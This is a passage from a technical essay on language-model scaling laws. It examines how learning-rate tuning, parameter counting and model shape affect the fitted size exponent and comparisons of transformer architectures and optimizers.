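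### How secure is the value of 0.5?

Attributing the gap to errors in the Kaplan study assumes that Chinchilla is right. Schaeffer and colleagues tested Chinchilla's robustness after noticing that its reported parameter counts don't match the model shapes it lists. The standard formula gives counts up to 15.2% lower than those reported. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

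When they deliberately changed every model's parameter count by the same percentage, the recommended TPP still stayed constant as compute grew. Adding or subtracting the same number of parameters for every model did more harm because it affects small models most. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the size exponent $a$ rose from 0.20 to 0.48. With $b$ at 0.37, $p$ therefore fell from 0.65 to 0.43. Leaving out embeddings is roughly a subtraction of this kind, so it pushes $p$ upwards, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' fit.

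These tests do not show whether any runs were mistuned. Hoffmann and colleagues did not sweep the learning rate at each size. Their peak rates fell from 0.0002 for the smallest models to 0.000125 for the largest, a much smaller change than the 5.4-fold fall in Porian and colleagues' tuned rates, so some bias from tuning could remain in the Chinchilla fits. The better evidence for 0.5 is that Porian and colleagues reached nearly the same value with tuned settings, different code and two other datasets, although at much smaller scales.

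The form of the scaling law can matter even when every run is well tuned. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) chose learning rates and batch sizes with Step Law so that mistuning would not distort their fits. They found that the benefit of more data depends on model size, which the Chinchilla formula rules out by adding separate terms for $N$ and $D$. Raising the sum of those two terms to a fitted power cut the average error on their largest held-out runs from 5.2% to 0.7%. At frontier-model compute, the optimal TPP under the two formulas differed by up to a factor of 100. IsoFLOP profiles don't assume that the terms add, so this criticism applies mainly to Hoffmann and colleagues' third method.

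### The share due to tuning

Porian and colleagues' sequence appears to give the tuned optimizer only 0.074 of the total fall in $p$ on RefinedWeb. But that step also removed the cosine decay added just before it. The fairer comparison is with the runs after the warmup correction, which had almost no decay either. Measured this way, the optimizer settings account for 0.105, and the total divides as follows:

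| Cause | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output layer not counted | 38% | 48% |
| Warmup too long | 31% | 28% |
| Batch size, learning rate and $\beta_2$ | 31% | 25% |

The shares depend somewhat on the order in which the corrections are applied. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimizer but kept the long warmup and the old way of counting, $p$ was 0.717 on RefinedWeb. By that comparison, the optimizer settings account for 35% of the total instead of 31%.

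Tuning explains 52% to 62% of the gap between the uncorrected law and Chinchilla if warmup length counts as tuning, and between a quarter and about a third if it doesn't. Warmup length could count because it is a training setting, and a warmup that doesn't finish before training ends keeps the learning rate too low.

The answer is different for the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues recommended, because their batch correction had already removed much of the optimizer problem. This is why the reproduction with tuned settings gives a similar value, 0.717. The remaining gap between 0.73 and 0.5 is therefore mostly due to the missing output layer and the long warmup.

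These shares apply to the reproduction, and nobody can repeat the analysis on the original runs because their data isn't public. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) had to use Porian and colleagues' long-warmup runs instead. The most important difference between the reproduction and the original runs is the learning rate. The reproduction gave every model a peak rate of 0.003, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' formula lowered the rate about threefold between 5 and 900 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' peak rates therefore followed the best ones more closely than a fixed rate does, and probably contributed less to the error in $p$ than the reproduction's did.

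## Do transformers prefer width to depth, or only seem to?

A transformer with 1.5 billion parameters outside its embeddings can have 6 blocks of width 4,544, 179 blocks of width 832, or anything in between. Kaplan and colleagues compared such shapes in 2020 and found that a wide range of aspect ratios (width divided by depth) worked almost equally well, with the best near 100. According to Dey and colleagues, many later language models have kept to that ratio. The four GPT-3 models listed earlier have ratios between 64 and 128.

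Kaplan and colleagues trained under SP, and their usual formula set the learning rate from the parameter count alone, so wide and deep models of the same size shared a rate. The scaling rules suggest that this favours wide models. Without a multiplier on the block outputs, the best Adam rate for hidden weights should be proportional to $1/(nL)$. Making a model four times as deep at a fixed parameter count halves its width, so the best rate falls by half. A shared rate that suits the wide model is therefore twice the best rate for the deep one. Plain muP should do even worse, because it doubles the rate when the width halves, giving the deep model four times its best rate.

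### Models with 2 to 179 blocks

Dey and colleagues repeated the comparison at 50 million, 300 million and 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters, the sizes that Kaplan and colleagues used. They compared 25 shapes at 20 tokens per parameter under muP, under a depth exponent of 0.5, and under CompleteP. Every run used the base learning rate of about 0.004 from their sweep of 2-block models.

The best aspect ratio under both muP and CompleteP was 32 for the smallest models, 43 for the middle ones and 62 for the largest. (An exponent of 0.5 favoured slightly wider models.) Leaving out the depth correction therefore didn't visibly change the best shape, but neighbouring shapes differed in ratio by about a factor of two, so the experiment could have missed a smaller shift. The missing correction also can't by itself explain why Kaplan and colleagues found a ratio near 100, because muP lacks it too.

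The parametrisation did change how much worse the very deep models were. The table gives the loss of the deepest shape minus the loss of the best shape, in nats. The results for the two smaller sizes come from longer runs.

| Parameters | TPP | Best shape (width × depth) | Deepest shape | muP | $\alpha = 0.5$ | CompleteP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50M | 200 | 512 × 16 | 256 × 63 | 0.106 | 0.124 | 0.091 |
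| 300M | 200 | 1,024 × 24 | 448 × 125 | 0.086 | 0.079 | 0.054 |
| 1.5B | 20 | 1,984 × 32 | 832 × 179 | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.044 |

CompleteP removed about a seventh of the deepest model's penalty under muP at 50 million parameters and nearly half of it at 1.5 billion. The deepest models still did worse than the best ones, so mistuning doesn't explain the whole penalty.

At 1.5 billion parameters, CompleteP models stayed within 1% of the best loss down to a width-to-depth ratio of 11.8, or about 96 blocks. muP models did so only down to 38.7, or about 44 blocks. This comparison exaggerates how much mistuning narrows the range of good shapes because, in their appendix, Dey and colleagues measure both ranges from CompleteP's best loss, and muP's best model was already 0.7% above that. If we measure each parametrisation from its own best loss, parabolas through the published losses put the 1% limits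 at ratios of about 16 for muP and 10 for CompleteP.

CompleteP also saved compute at every shape. Its loss was 0.016 nats lower than muP's at the best shape and 0.056 nats lower at 179 blocks. By the team's scaling law, reducing the loss by 1% takes about a fifth more compute, so these small differences correspond to savings of 11.8% and 34.4%. On tests of common sense, knowledge and reading, the 179-block CompleteP model averaged 54.3% accuracy, the same as muP's best shape, while the 179-block muP model scored 52.0%.

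Nobody tuned the learning rate separately for each shape. The 179-block muP model used a rate from a model one-ninetieth as deep, so its extra loss reflects both a poor learning rate and any separate advantage of CompleteP's smaller block multiplier.

The best width-to-depth ratio roughly doubled while the parameter count grew thirtyfold. Extending that trend to GPT-3's 175 billion parameters gives a ratio of about 160, close to the 128 that OpenAI used, although three points from such widely spaced shapes are a weak basis for extrapolation. Part of the trend may come from the embedding and output tables, which grow with width but not with depth. They make up half of the parameters in the best 50-million-parameter model but only 12% in the best 1.5-billion-parameter one, so extra width adds relatively more parameters in small models.

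### The Gemstones models

In *Gemstones*, McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2025) trained 22 transformers to study how design choices affect scaling laws. The models have 50 million to 2 billion parameters, widths from 256 to 3,072 and depths from 3 to 80 blocks. They trained each model on 350 billion tokens with a constant learning rate after warmup, and released more than 4,000 checkpoints.

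They set the learning rate to

$$\eta = \frac{5}{n\sqrt{L}}$$

The formula gives models of the same size almost the same learning rate, whatever their shape, because $n\sqrt{L}$ is the square root of $n^2L$, which is proportional to the number of parameters in the blocks. For the three shapes with about a billion parameters, the rate is 0.00065 at 36 blocks, 0.00066 at 18 and 0.00069 at 8.

Dey and colleagues criticise this rule as an incomplete version of the $\alpha = 0.5$ parametrisation. They argue that it allows neither stable training nor transfer, which put the deeper models at a disadvantage and led McLeish and colleagues to conclude that shallower models are best. The theory partly supports this argument. The Gemstones models have no multiplier on their block outputs. They start with smaller weights at the end of each block, which limits the initial growth of the residual stream,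 but this doesn't make Adam's updates to those weights smaller. Going from 8 blocks to 36 at a fixed size should therefore lower the best learning rate by a factor of 2.1, but the rule hardly lowers the learning rate.

The evidence from training supports the criticism less. McLeish and colleagues swept the learning rate on four models with extreme shapes, including two with about 2 billion parameters that had 12 and 50 blocks. After they rescaled the rates by the rule, the best base rate was about 5 for all four. This suggests that the deep models' rates weren't far off, although the sweep lasted only 1,000 steps and the main runs were more than 80 times as long.

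The widest models were also the ones that became unstable. Some had loss spikes after 50 billion tokens, and the team restarted them with initial weights and learning rates meant for deeper models. For example, the 8-block model of width 2,560 got the learning rate for 26 blocks, which is lower by a factor of 1.8. Any bias from instability could therefore have made wide models look worse.

### Two versions of the same study

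Dey and colleagues were responding to the first version of *Gemstones*, from February 2025, which fitted a scaling law with separate terms for width and depth and found that the best aspect ratio rises slowly with compute. It also advised developers unsure of the best shape to choose a model that is too wide over one too narrow. The revised version, from September 2025, drops that law and the general advice. It reports that deeper models reached a lower loss for the same FLOPs, while wider ones reached it in fewer GPU-hours.

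Both versions report the same 22 models, learning-rate rule and figures for wasted compute, so the new emphasis on depth came from a different analysis, not from better-tuned runs. Even in the first version, the preference for wide models was based mainly on their faster training and on how wasteful very narrow models were. Dey and colleagues' summary of the first version was too strong, and it doesn't fit the revised version at all.

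In the revised version, benchmark accuracy rose with depth among the three models with about a billion parameters, at roughly equal compute. The deepest had an aspect ratio of 36, and the next deepest had 100. Dey and colleagues' best ratio, 62, falls between them, so the two studies are compatible. In both studies, adding depth stopped helping at some point. The least efficient Gemstones models were very narrow, and the worst needed 55% more compute than the best shapes to reach the same loss.

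The difference in training time depends on the hardware and software, so a developer with another set-up could get a different ranking. In McLeish and colleagues' experiments, the worst shape needed 358% more GPU-hours than the best ones. They split each matrix across several GPUs, which works better for large matrices, and did not use pipeline parallelism, which puts different blocks on different GPUs. Dey and colleagues point out that models with more blocks respond more slowly, but that narrow models suit hardware with little memory, which can load one block at a time.

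### Half the learning rate

McLeish and colleagues also trained the models at half the learning rate, for 100 billion tokens, and refitted the model-size exponent $p$ with two methods. One is a variant of the envelope method that uses only the corners of the lower boundary (the "hull"), and the other fits the whole loss formula. In their results table, they label the half-rate fits as using all tokens and compare them with the main fits, which use up to 350 billion. Since the half-rate runs stopped at 100 billion, a fairer comparison is with the main fits limited to the first 100 billion.

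| Method | $p$, main runs, all tokens | $p$, main runs, first 100B | $p$, half rate | Published change | Change at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull, embeddings counted | 0.458 | 0.499 | 0.513 | +0.055 | +0.014 |
| Hull, embeddings left out | 0.569 | 0.627 | 0.622 | +0.054 | −0.005 |
| Formula, embeddings counted | 0.697 | 0.699 | 0.674 | −0.023 | −0.025 |
| Formula, embeddings left out | 0.714 | 0.703 | 0.693 | −0.021 | −0.010 |

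With the hull method, most of the published change came from the shorter runs rather than the lower learning rate. When runs were the same length, halving the learning rate changed $p$ by at most 0.025. Other choices had much larger effects. Lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of each run raised $p$ from 0.499 to 0.597 with the first method, and using only checkpoints after 120 billion tokens gave 0.799.

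This is good evidence that $p$ was not very sensitive to the overall learning rate in these models. We can infer little from it about shape, because the published ablation refits $p$ but not the best aspect ratio. The losses would be more informative. Suppose the original rate suited the billion-parameter model with 8 blocks but was 2.1 times too high for the one with 36. With the curvature that Fong and colleagues measured, halving the rate would then improve the deeper model's loss by about 0.02 nats relative to the shallower model's. McLeish and colleagues report only that losses were marginally higher at the lower rate.

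### The Depth Delusion

The strongest claim against deep transformers comes from Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*. They trained 30 models with up to about 7 billion parameters and concluded that, beyond a critical depth, adding blocks raises the loss even though it adds parameters. Their largest comparisons were between models of similar size:

| Size | Better shape | Aspect ratio | Loss | Deeper shape | Aspect ratio | Loss | Gap (nats) |
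|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1,792 × 24 | 75 | 2.821 | 1,024 × 80 | 13 | 2.978 | 0.157 |
| 3B | 2,432 × 40 | 61 | 2.519 | 1,792 × 72 | 25 | 2.681 | 0.162 |
| 7B | 4,096 × 32 | 128 | 2.298 | 2,816 × 64 | 44 | 2.417 | 0.119 |

The better shapes have ordinary aspect ratios, close to those that Kaplan and colleagues or Dey and colleagues would recommend, but the deeper models did unusually badly. At a billion parameters, a ratio of 13 raised the loss by 5.6%. On the same dataset, SlimPajama, a similar ratio raised the loss of Dey and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter CompleteP models by only about 1%. Even their 179-block muP model, with a ratio of 4.6, was only 3.6% worse than muP's best shape.

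The difference in size explains very little of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter models. The 32-block model has 6.86 billion parameters. The paper gives the 64-block model's size as 6.38 billion in some places and 7.08 billion in another, but its width and depth imply the lower figure. By the Chinchilla law, a 7% difference in size changes the loss by less than 0.01 nats.

### Could tuning explain the gap?

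Fahim and Karim list the same peak learning rate (0.0003), warmup length and weight decay for every model. They don't describe a sweep or any correction for width or depth. In the 7-billion-parameter comparison, the 64-block model is 1.45 times narrower than the 32-block model, which raises its best learning rate, and twice as deep, which lowers it. Under the $1/(nL)$ rule, its best rate should be about 1.4 times lower than the 32-block model's.

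The effect of that difference depends on how far the shared rate was from the best one. The paper's largest runs used up to 140 billion tokens. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained for that long, Bjorck and colleagues' formula gives a best rate of about 0.0002, or 0.00015 after a square-root correction for the smaller batch. The shared rate would then be twice the best rate for the 32-block model and 2.8 times the best rate for the 64-block one.

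With the curvature from Fong and colleagues' sweeps, those errors would put the deeper model 0.011 nats behind, about a tenth of the measured gap. With the much steeper curve from the 24-block MuonH model, the deficit would be 0.08 nats, two thirds of the gap. Neither curve comes from a model like these, and an error of 2.8 is too large for the parabola to be reliable. Mistuning could therefore be a minor cause or the main one. Training both shapes at several learning rates would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

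Random variation is another possible cause, because every run used the same seed. The paper's standard errors describe how much the loss fluctuated near the end of one run, not how much it would differ between runs. A gap of 0.12 nats is too large for ordinary seed noise, but noise or instability may explain some of the smaller results. At width 512, the loss was 3.435 with 16 blocks, 3.468 with 24 and 3.441 with 32. Fahim and Karim interpret the rise at 24 blocks as the critical depth and the later fall as the benefit of extra parameters, but a single unlucky run at 24 blocks would produce the same pattern.

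### Weak gradients in early blocks

Fahim and Karim's explanation is that gradients shrink as they travel back through the network, so the earliest blocks learn too little. They found that the number of blocks a gradient can cross before shrinking to 37% of its original size grows with width $n$ as $n^{0.44}$. By their fit, this number is about 32 at width 512, so in a 24-block model the first block would still receive nearly half the gradient of the last.

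AdamW also largely cancels out gradient size, so smaller gradients don't by themselves mean slower learning. They would matter if they were also noisier, but the published measurements cover only gradient size. Fahim and Karim took those measurements after 1,000 steps, halfway through the 2,000-step learning-rate warmup, so they may not represent the rest of training.

The paper's scaling law adds a penalty for depth to the usual terms for model size and data:

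$$\text{Penalty} = \frac{\gamma}{n^{\mu}}\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{L - L_{\text{crit}}}{L_{\text{crit}}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{crit}}$ is the critical depth. The fitted constants are $\gamma = 0.18$ and $\mu = 0.35$, and $L_{\text{crit}}$ is about $2.43 \ln n$. If we put these numbers into the formula as written, the penalty is 0.026 nats for the 64-block model and 0.006 for the 32-block one. The difference of 0.02 nats is a sixth of the gap that the law is supposed to explain. The law's typical error across all 30 models is 0.113 nats, almost as large as the gap itself.

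Fahim and Karim also suggest that GPT-3, with 96 blocks, is about four times deeper than its critical depth of 23. They calculate that critical depth with the logarithmic formula, although they report that a power law fits their gradient measurements much better. If the critical depth is 15 at width 512 and grows with width $n$ as $n^{0.44}$, GPT-3's would be about 62. Their best 3-billion-parameter model has 40 blocks, about twice the critical depth of 19 that the logarithmic formula gives.

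Their recommendations for larger models have another problem. They derive a best width that grows as $C^{0.34}$ and a best depth that grows as $C^{0.12}$. Parameter count is proportional to $n^2L$, so it would grow as $C^{0.80}$, faster than even the $C^{0.73}$ that Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

### Separate terms for width and depth

A transformer can have a best shape without any critical depth. It's enough for width and depth to have separate diminishing returns, as in the law from the first version of *Gemstones*:

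$$\text{Loss} = E + G n^{-s} + H L^{-t} + A N^{-a} + B D^{-b}$$

At a fixed number of parameters and tokens, only the width and depth terms, $Gn^{-s}$ and $HL^{-t}$, can change. Doubling the width then means dividing the depth by four. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$s\,G n^{-s} = 2t\,H L^{-t}$$

The width term is large in very narrow models and the depth term is large in very shallow ones, and the best shape balances the two. Across the best shapes, depth grows as $n^{s/t}$. If returns from depth diminish faster than returns from width, $t$ is larger than $s$ and the best aspect ratio rises with model size.

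Dey and colleagues' results fit this pattern. From the smallest of their best shapes to the largest, width grew 3.9-fold while depth doubled, which gives an $s/t$ of about 0.5. Fahim and Karim's exponents give 0.35. A 2020 theory by Levine and colleagues also predicts that the best aspect ratio rises with size. The theory is based on how complex a relationship between inputs a transformer can represent, and it predicts that the best depth of a large model grows only with the logarithm of its width.

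These sources agree on the direction, but the best ratio may depend on the task. McLeish and colleagues cite a study that found a best ratio of about 5 for models of mathematical problems. They also cite Google's report on Gemma 2, in which the deeper of two 9-billion-parameter models did slightly better.

Fitting separate terms for width and depth doesn't show that the preference for width comes from the architecture, because the depth term can include regret from a mistuned learning rate. If a shared learning rate is too high for deep models, their extra loss makes the returns from depth appear to run out sooner. A penalty that starts at a critical depth and then grows, like Fahim and Karim's, could describe mistuned models just as well.

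Dey and colleagues' comparison gives better evidence for a real optimum. Switching from muP to CompleteP lowered the loss much more for the deepest models than for the best ones, but the best shape on their grid stayed the same. An exponent of 0.5 favoured slightly wider models, and the best ratio rose with size under all three parametrisations. Some of the penalty that remains for very deep models under CompleteP could come from tuning, since the team didn't sweep the learning rate for each shape.

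## How can a study separate tuning from architecture?

When design A reaches a lower loss than design B, part of the gap may come from tuning. Each measured loss includes some regret $R$, so

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + R_B - R_A$$

where the true gap is the one we would see with both designs at their own best settings. Regret can't be negative, so the true gap is at least the measured gap minus $R_B$. If B trails by 0.03 nats and its regret is at most 0.01, at least 0.02 nats of the gap come from the design. If its regret could be as high as 0.04, B might actually be the better design. A's regret can't explain A's lead, since it would only mean that the true lead is larger.

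A study can attribute a gap between two designs to architecture only if the gap exceeds the trailing design's largest plausible regret (how much better tuning could improve it), plus a margin for random variation between runs. To estimate the true gap, the study needs an upper bound on the regret of both designs.

### Putting a limit on regret

The first step is to sweep the learning rate separately for each design. Each sweep has to bracket the optimum, meaning the rates tested just above and below the best one both give a higher loss. If the best rate is the lowest or highest tested, the true optimum could be far outside the range.

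Once a sweep includes learning rates on both sides of the optimum, the spacing between them bounds the remaining error. The table gives the largest regret when the sweep picks the tested rate nearest the optimum. One column uses the curvature from Fong and colleagues' AdamW sweeps, and the other uses the much steeper curve of the 24-block MuonH model.

| Spacing between rates | Largest error in the rate | Regret, gentle curve (nats) | Regret, steep curve (nats) |
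|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| 4 times | 2 times | 0.009 | 0.070 |

The same spacing can be fine for one design and too coarse for another. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, tested two versions of a transformer whose attention layers can also look up information from earlier layers. The pre-norm version normalises the input of each layer, and the post-norm version normalises the residual stream after each addition. These are their losses at 24 blocks:

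| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | – | 2.864 | 2.773 | 2.764 | 2.775 |
| Post-norm | 3.443 | 2.933 | 2.912 | 3.842 | 4.893 |

At a shared rate of 0.002, the post-norm version trails by 1.08 nats. With each version at its own best tested rate, it trails by 0.15 nats, and even this may overstate the gap. A parabola through the best post-norm result and its two neighbours has a minimum loss of about 2.80 near a rate of 0.0007, which would reduce the gap to 0.04 nats. The parabola isn't reliable because training had clearly gone wrong at 0.002, but one more run at 0.0007 would show how much of the 0.15-nat gap remains at that rate.

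The second step is to repeat the sweeps at several model sizes, shapes and training lengths, because the best learning rate can change differently for each architecture. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) compared ordinary transformers with looped ones, using a rate of 0.001 for the ordinary models and 0.0015 for the looped ones at 778 million parameters. Switching the ordinary models to 0.0015 lowered their loss by 0.0045 nats at 16 layers but raised it by 0.0076 at 48. The switch therefore changes the comparison between 16 and 48 layers by 0.012 nats, even though the architecture is the same.

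Finally, the study should report the regret and account for it in the conclusions. For a scaling law, this means adjusting the measured losses by the largest plausible regret and refitting. The adjustment should follow the pattern that would most weaken the claim, such as no regret in the smallest models and the maximum in the largest.

### One base rate for looped and ordinary models

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, from April 2026, comes close to this procedure. Every model in its main experiment performs 20 block computations per token. The ordinary model has 20 different blocks. The looped models have two blocks at the start, two at the end, and a middle section of 8, 4 or 2 blocks that runs 2, 4 or 8 times, respectively. At the same width, all the models use about the same compute per token, but the looped models have 31% to 61% as many parameters as the ordinary one.

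Across six compute budgets, the best looped models trailed the best ordinary ones by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two loops, 0.05 to 0.08 with four, and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. To check whether tuning could explain these gaps, the team swept eight learning rates between 0.008 and 0.024 at width 640. The best rate was about 0.014 for both looped and ordinary models. Repeating the sweeps at widths 512 and 896, and at 10, 20 and 40 TPP, gave the limit of 0.005 nats on regret mentioned earlier.

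The looped models' disadvantage passes the test, since the smallest gap is about six times that limit and much larger than the random variation. Repeating the best models at the largest budget with three seeds gave standard deviations of at most 0.003 nats.

The check is incomplete. The published transfer curves cover the ordinary model and the one with four loops, but not those with two or eight. The main experiment extended to width 2,176 and, for ordinary models, to as few as 2 TPP, well outside the range of the sweeps. The sweeps varied only the learning rate for the hidden matrices and kept the rates for the embedding and output layers fixed. The batch size of 262,144 tokens was the best of three but also the smallest, so an even smaller one might have worked better. Still, to erase even the smallest loss gap between the looped and ordinary models, these omissions would have to have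 raised the looped models' loss by about 0.025 nats more than the ordinary models' loss.

Regret matters more for the study's main measurement, the exponent $\varphi$. The study treats running a section with $N_{\text{rec}}$ parameters $r$ times as equivalent to having $r^{\varphi}N_{\text{rec}}$ separate parameters. If $\varphi$ is 1, repeating the section is as good as adding new ones, and if $\varphi$ is 0, repeating it has no benefit. The fit gives $\varphi = 0.46$ (95% interval 0.41 to 0.53).

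That interval comes from resampling the runs, so it doesn't account for errors that affect all the looped models. For four loops at the largest budget, a rough calculation from the fitted law puts the true $\varphi$ at about 0.51 if only the looped models had a regret of 0.005 nats, and at about 0.41 if only the ordinary models had it. The uncertainty from tuning is thus nearly as large as the published interval, but $\varphi$ stays far from both 0 and 1.

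### Tuned at 400 million parameters, shared at 1.6 billion

*DepthBench* compares ten ways of passing information between layers. They include hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several that the model learns to mix, and attention residuals, which let each layer select from the outputs of all earlier layers. The main models have about 400 million parameters and range from 16 blocks of width 1,216 to 70 blocks of width 640.

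At this size, Wang and colleagues swept the learning rate for nearly every method, usually over four values, each 2 to 2.5 times the last. Eight methods used 0.002. One needed 0.01, and another did best at 0.001 and diverged at 0.002, so using the same rate for every method would have given misleading results for both.

Going from 16 to 32 blocks raised the ordinary transformer's loss from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered it from 2.729 to 2.699 with hyper-connections and from 2.751 to 2.718 with attention residuals. The pre-norm sweep in the earlier table has a curvature of about 0.031, close to Fong and colleagues' value, so the spacing between learning rates adds at most about 0.003 nats to the loss. If the other methods have similar curves, the opposite effects of depth are real at this size. They also limit how far the earlier aspect-ratio results apply, since those came from transformers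 with ordinary residual connections.

At 1.6 billion parameters, every method used a learning rate of 0.0005, which the paper describes as common practice. Attention residuals still benefited from depth, but hyper-connections no longer clearly did. Wang and colleagues suggest that hyper-connections are more sensitive to their settings and may need finer tuning at each scale. This is plausible, since one of the 500-million-parameter runs with hyper-connections had exploding gradients. But without a learning-rate sweep at 1.6 billion parameters, nobody can tell whether the benefit disappeared or was masked by a poorly suited learning rate.

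There is some evidence that a learning rate of 0.0005 was too low. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) swept the rate for each method at 1.5 billion parameters, and its published loss curves at that size use 0.001. Those runs were three times as long as those in *DepthBench*, which should have made the best rate lower. A rate that is too low for every shape does less harm to the deeper ones, because their best rates are usually lower. It would therefore exaggerate the benefits of depth, which also makes the result for attention residuals less certain.

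*Depth Memory* also shows how an untuned learning rate can spread from one study to the next. It introduces a method that gives each token a small memory of earlier layer outputs. In the paper's main tests, this method had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the loss) at both model sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, it reached 9.15, against 9.25 for the best rival, a gap of 0.011 nats in loss. At 400 million, the figures were 12.08 and 12.12, a gap of 0.003 nats, which the spacing of the sweep and ordinary seed noise could easily explain.

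In a further comparison across aspect ratios, González-Martínez and colleagues reused the learning rates from *DepthBench* without tuning them for the new method. At 400 million parameters, the rival methods already had tuned rates, so this can only have hurt the new method, and a difference in tuning cannot explain its leads. At 1.6 billion, the rivals' rates were also untuned, so the rivals' regret could account for some of the new method's lead.

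### Faster optimizers and weak baselines

Comparisons of optimizers have the same problem, and regret is easy to overlook because papers usually report speed-ups. In the earlier scaling-law example, limited data added 0.1 nats to the loss and the exponent of the data term was 0.35, so doubling the tokens would lower the loss by about 0.02 nats. A learning rate wrong by a factor of two raises the loss by about 0.009 nats on a gentle curve, so a perfectly tuned rival would seem about 1.3 times as fast even if it were no better.

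*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the claimed progress over AdamW came from weak baselines. Many papers had reported speed-ups of up to 2 times, often against AdamW with GPT-3's settings. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model.

They then tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers by changing one setting at a time until no change helped, and repeated this for six combinations of model size and training length. Sharing settings would have been unfair even between similar optimizers, since Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with 0.1. With every optimizer tuned, no speed-up over AdamW exceeded 1.4 times. The speed-up from Muon and similar optimizers shrank from about 1.3 or 1.4 times in the smallest models to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion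 parameters.

This decline is less certain than the result for small models. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings at 1.2 billion parameters from smaller models instead of sweeping them, and in the example above, a speed-up of 1.1 times corresponds to only 0.003 nats. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, cite another study in which Muon and related optimizers, with carefully scaled settings, kept an advantage of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. So some of the decline could be regret.

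Ramani and Jain argue that the optimizer changes the exponent of a scaling law, but their experiment shows why a study must also vary training length. In a simple regression model, loss fell as model size grew, with an exponent of 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 under a method that uses the curvature of the loss. They stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps, whereas the other method solved the problem exactly. With enough steps, gradient descent would approach the same solution, so the difference in exponents may hold only for short runs.

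Careful tuning doesn't settle every optimizer ranking. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, published at about the same time, found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement mostly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of at most 100,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000. The two AdamW variants average out gradient noise, which helps most with small batches. Both rankings could be correct for the hardware each team had.

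### Tuning every run in particle physics

*How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) goes furthest towards tuning every model in a scaling study. Its transformers identify which kind of particle produced a jet, a narrow spray of particles in a collider. The paper defines a fair comparison as a search within a search:

$$\min_{\text{design}}\;\;\min_{N,\,D,\,n/L,\,B,\,\eta}\;\text{Loss} \qquad \text{with cost} \le \text{budget}$$

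The designs share only the budget, and each gets its own best model size $N$, amount of data $D$, aspect ratio $n/L$, batch size $B$ and learning rate $\eta$.

Sweeping all of these for every run would cost too much, so the team predicted them. They used CompleteP, with the corrections from *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, to remove the effect of model size on the learning rate. The best rate didn't change with width, but it still fell with depth roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$, so they added a correction for that. At one reference size they swept the learning rate for many batch sizes and training lengths, and fitted

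$$\eta^* = \eta_0\left(\frac{B}{500}\right)^{\kappa}\left(\frac{2\times10^7}{D}\right)^{\lambda}$$

with $B$ and $D$ in jets. They fitted this formula separately for a model that only classifies jets and for one that also learns four related tasks:

| | Classification only | All five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| $\eta_0$ | 0.00029 | 0.00061 |
| $\kappa$ | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The two models have nearly the same architecture, but their best learning rates differ by a factor of two at the reference point. The five-task model reached a lower classification loss at every compute budget in the study. If both models had been trained at the five-task model's best rate, part of that lead would have come from the other model's suboptimal learning rate.

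The whole study took about 97,000 A100 GPU-hours. The tuning runs made up 1,719 of the 2,938 runs but only 5% of the GPU-hours, because they used small models and short training. The grid of models for the scaling laws used the most GPU-hours, and the team would have needed it anyway.

The study can't show that better tuning changes which architecture performs best. It compares training tasks and sets of inputs, not architectures, and doesn't repeat the comparison with shared settings. The closest thing to a before-and-after result is the model-size exponent $p$, which was between 0.49 and 0.55 here and 0.10 in an earlier study of the same kind of model. But the earlier study also trained repeatedly on a limited dataset, so tuning isn't the only difference.

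### Is sensitivity part of the design?

A developer who can't afford to sweep learning rates on the largest model could object that nobody gets to use a design at its theoretical best. If hyper-connections fail at a slightly wrong learning rate, that is a real disadvantage, and a comparison that hides it by tuning the learning rate is misleading. DeepSeek developed its constrained version of hyper-connections largely because the original was unstable at scale.

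The objection is right about what developers need, but a single run at a shared learning rate measures how far that rate is from each design's optimum, not how sensitive the design is to the rate. A fragile design can outperform a robust one if the shared rate happens to be close to the fragile design's optimum and far from the robust one's.

Sensitivity is better measured as the curvature of the loss, or as the regret that remains after a realistic amount of tuning. Suppose one design is 0.01 nats better at its optimum but has the steep curve from the first table, while the other has the gentle curve. The first design loses its advantage once both learning rates are wrong by a factor of about 1.3. A developer who can predict the best rate to within 10% should therefore choose the first design, but one who can only guess it to within a factor of two should choose the second. Developers couldn't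 make this choice from the tuned loss alone, or from the loss at a shared rate alone.

Comparing designs under a fixed recipe is fair when the recipe is part of the question. A team that wants to add a new component to an existing training run without running another sweep needs to know how the component performs at the current settings. The same applies when hardware fixes the batch size. A fixed recipe is also enough when sweeps have shown that it hurts each design's performance very little, as in the looped-model study, or when it was tuned for the old design and the new one still performs better. If the new design performs worse under the old design's settings, the result is weak evidence about the architecture until someone has tuned the new design.
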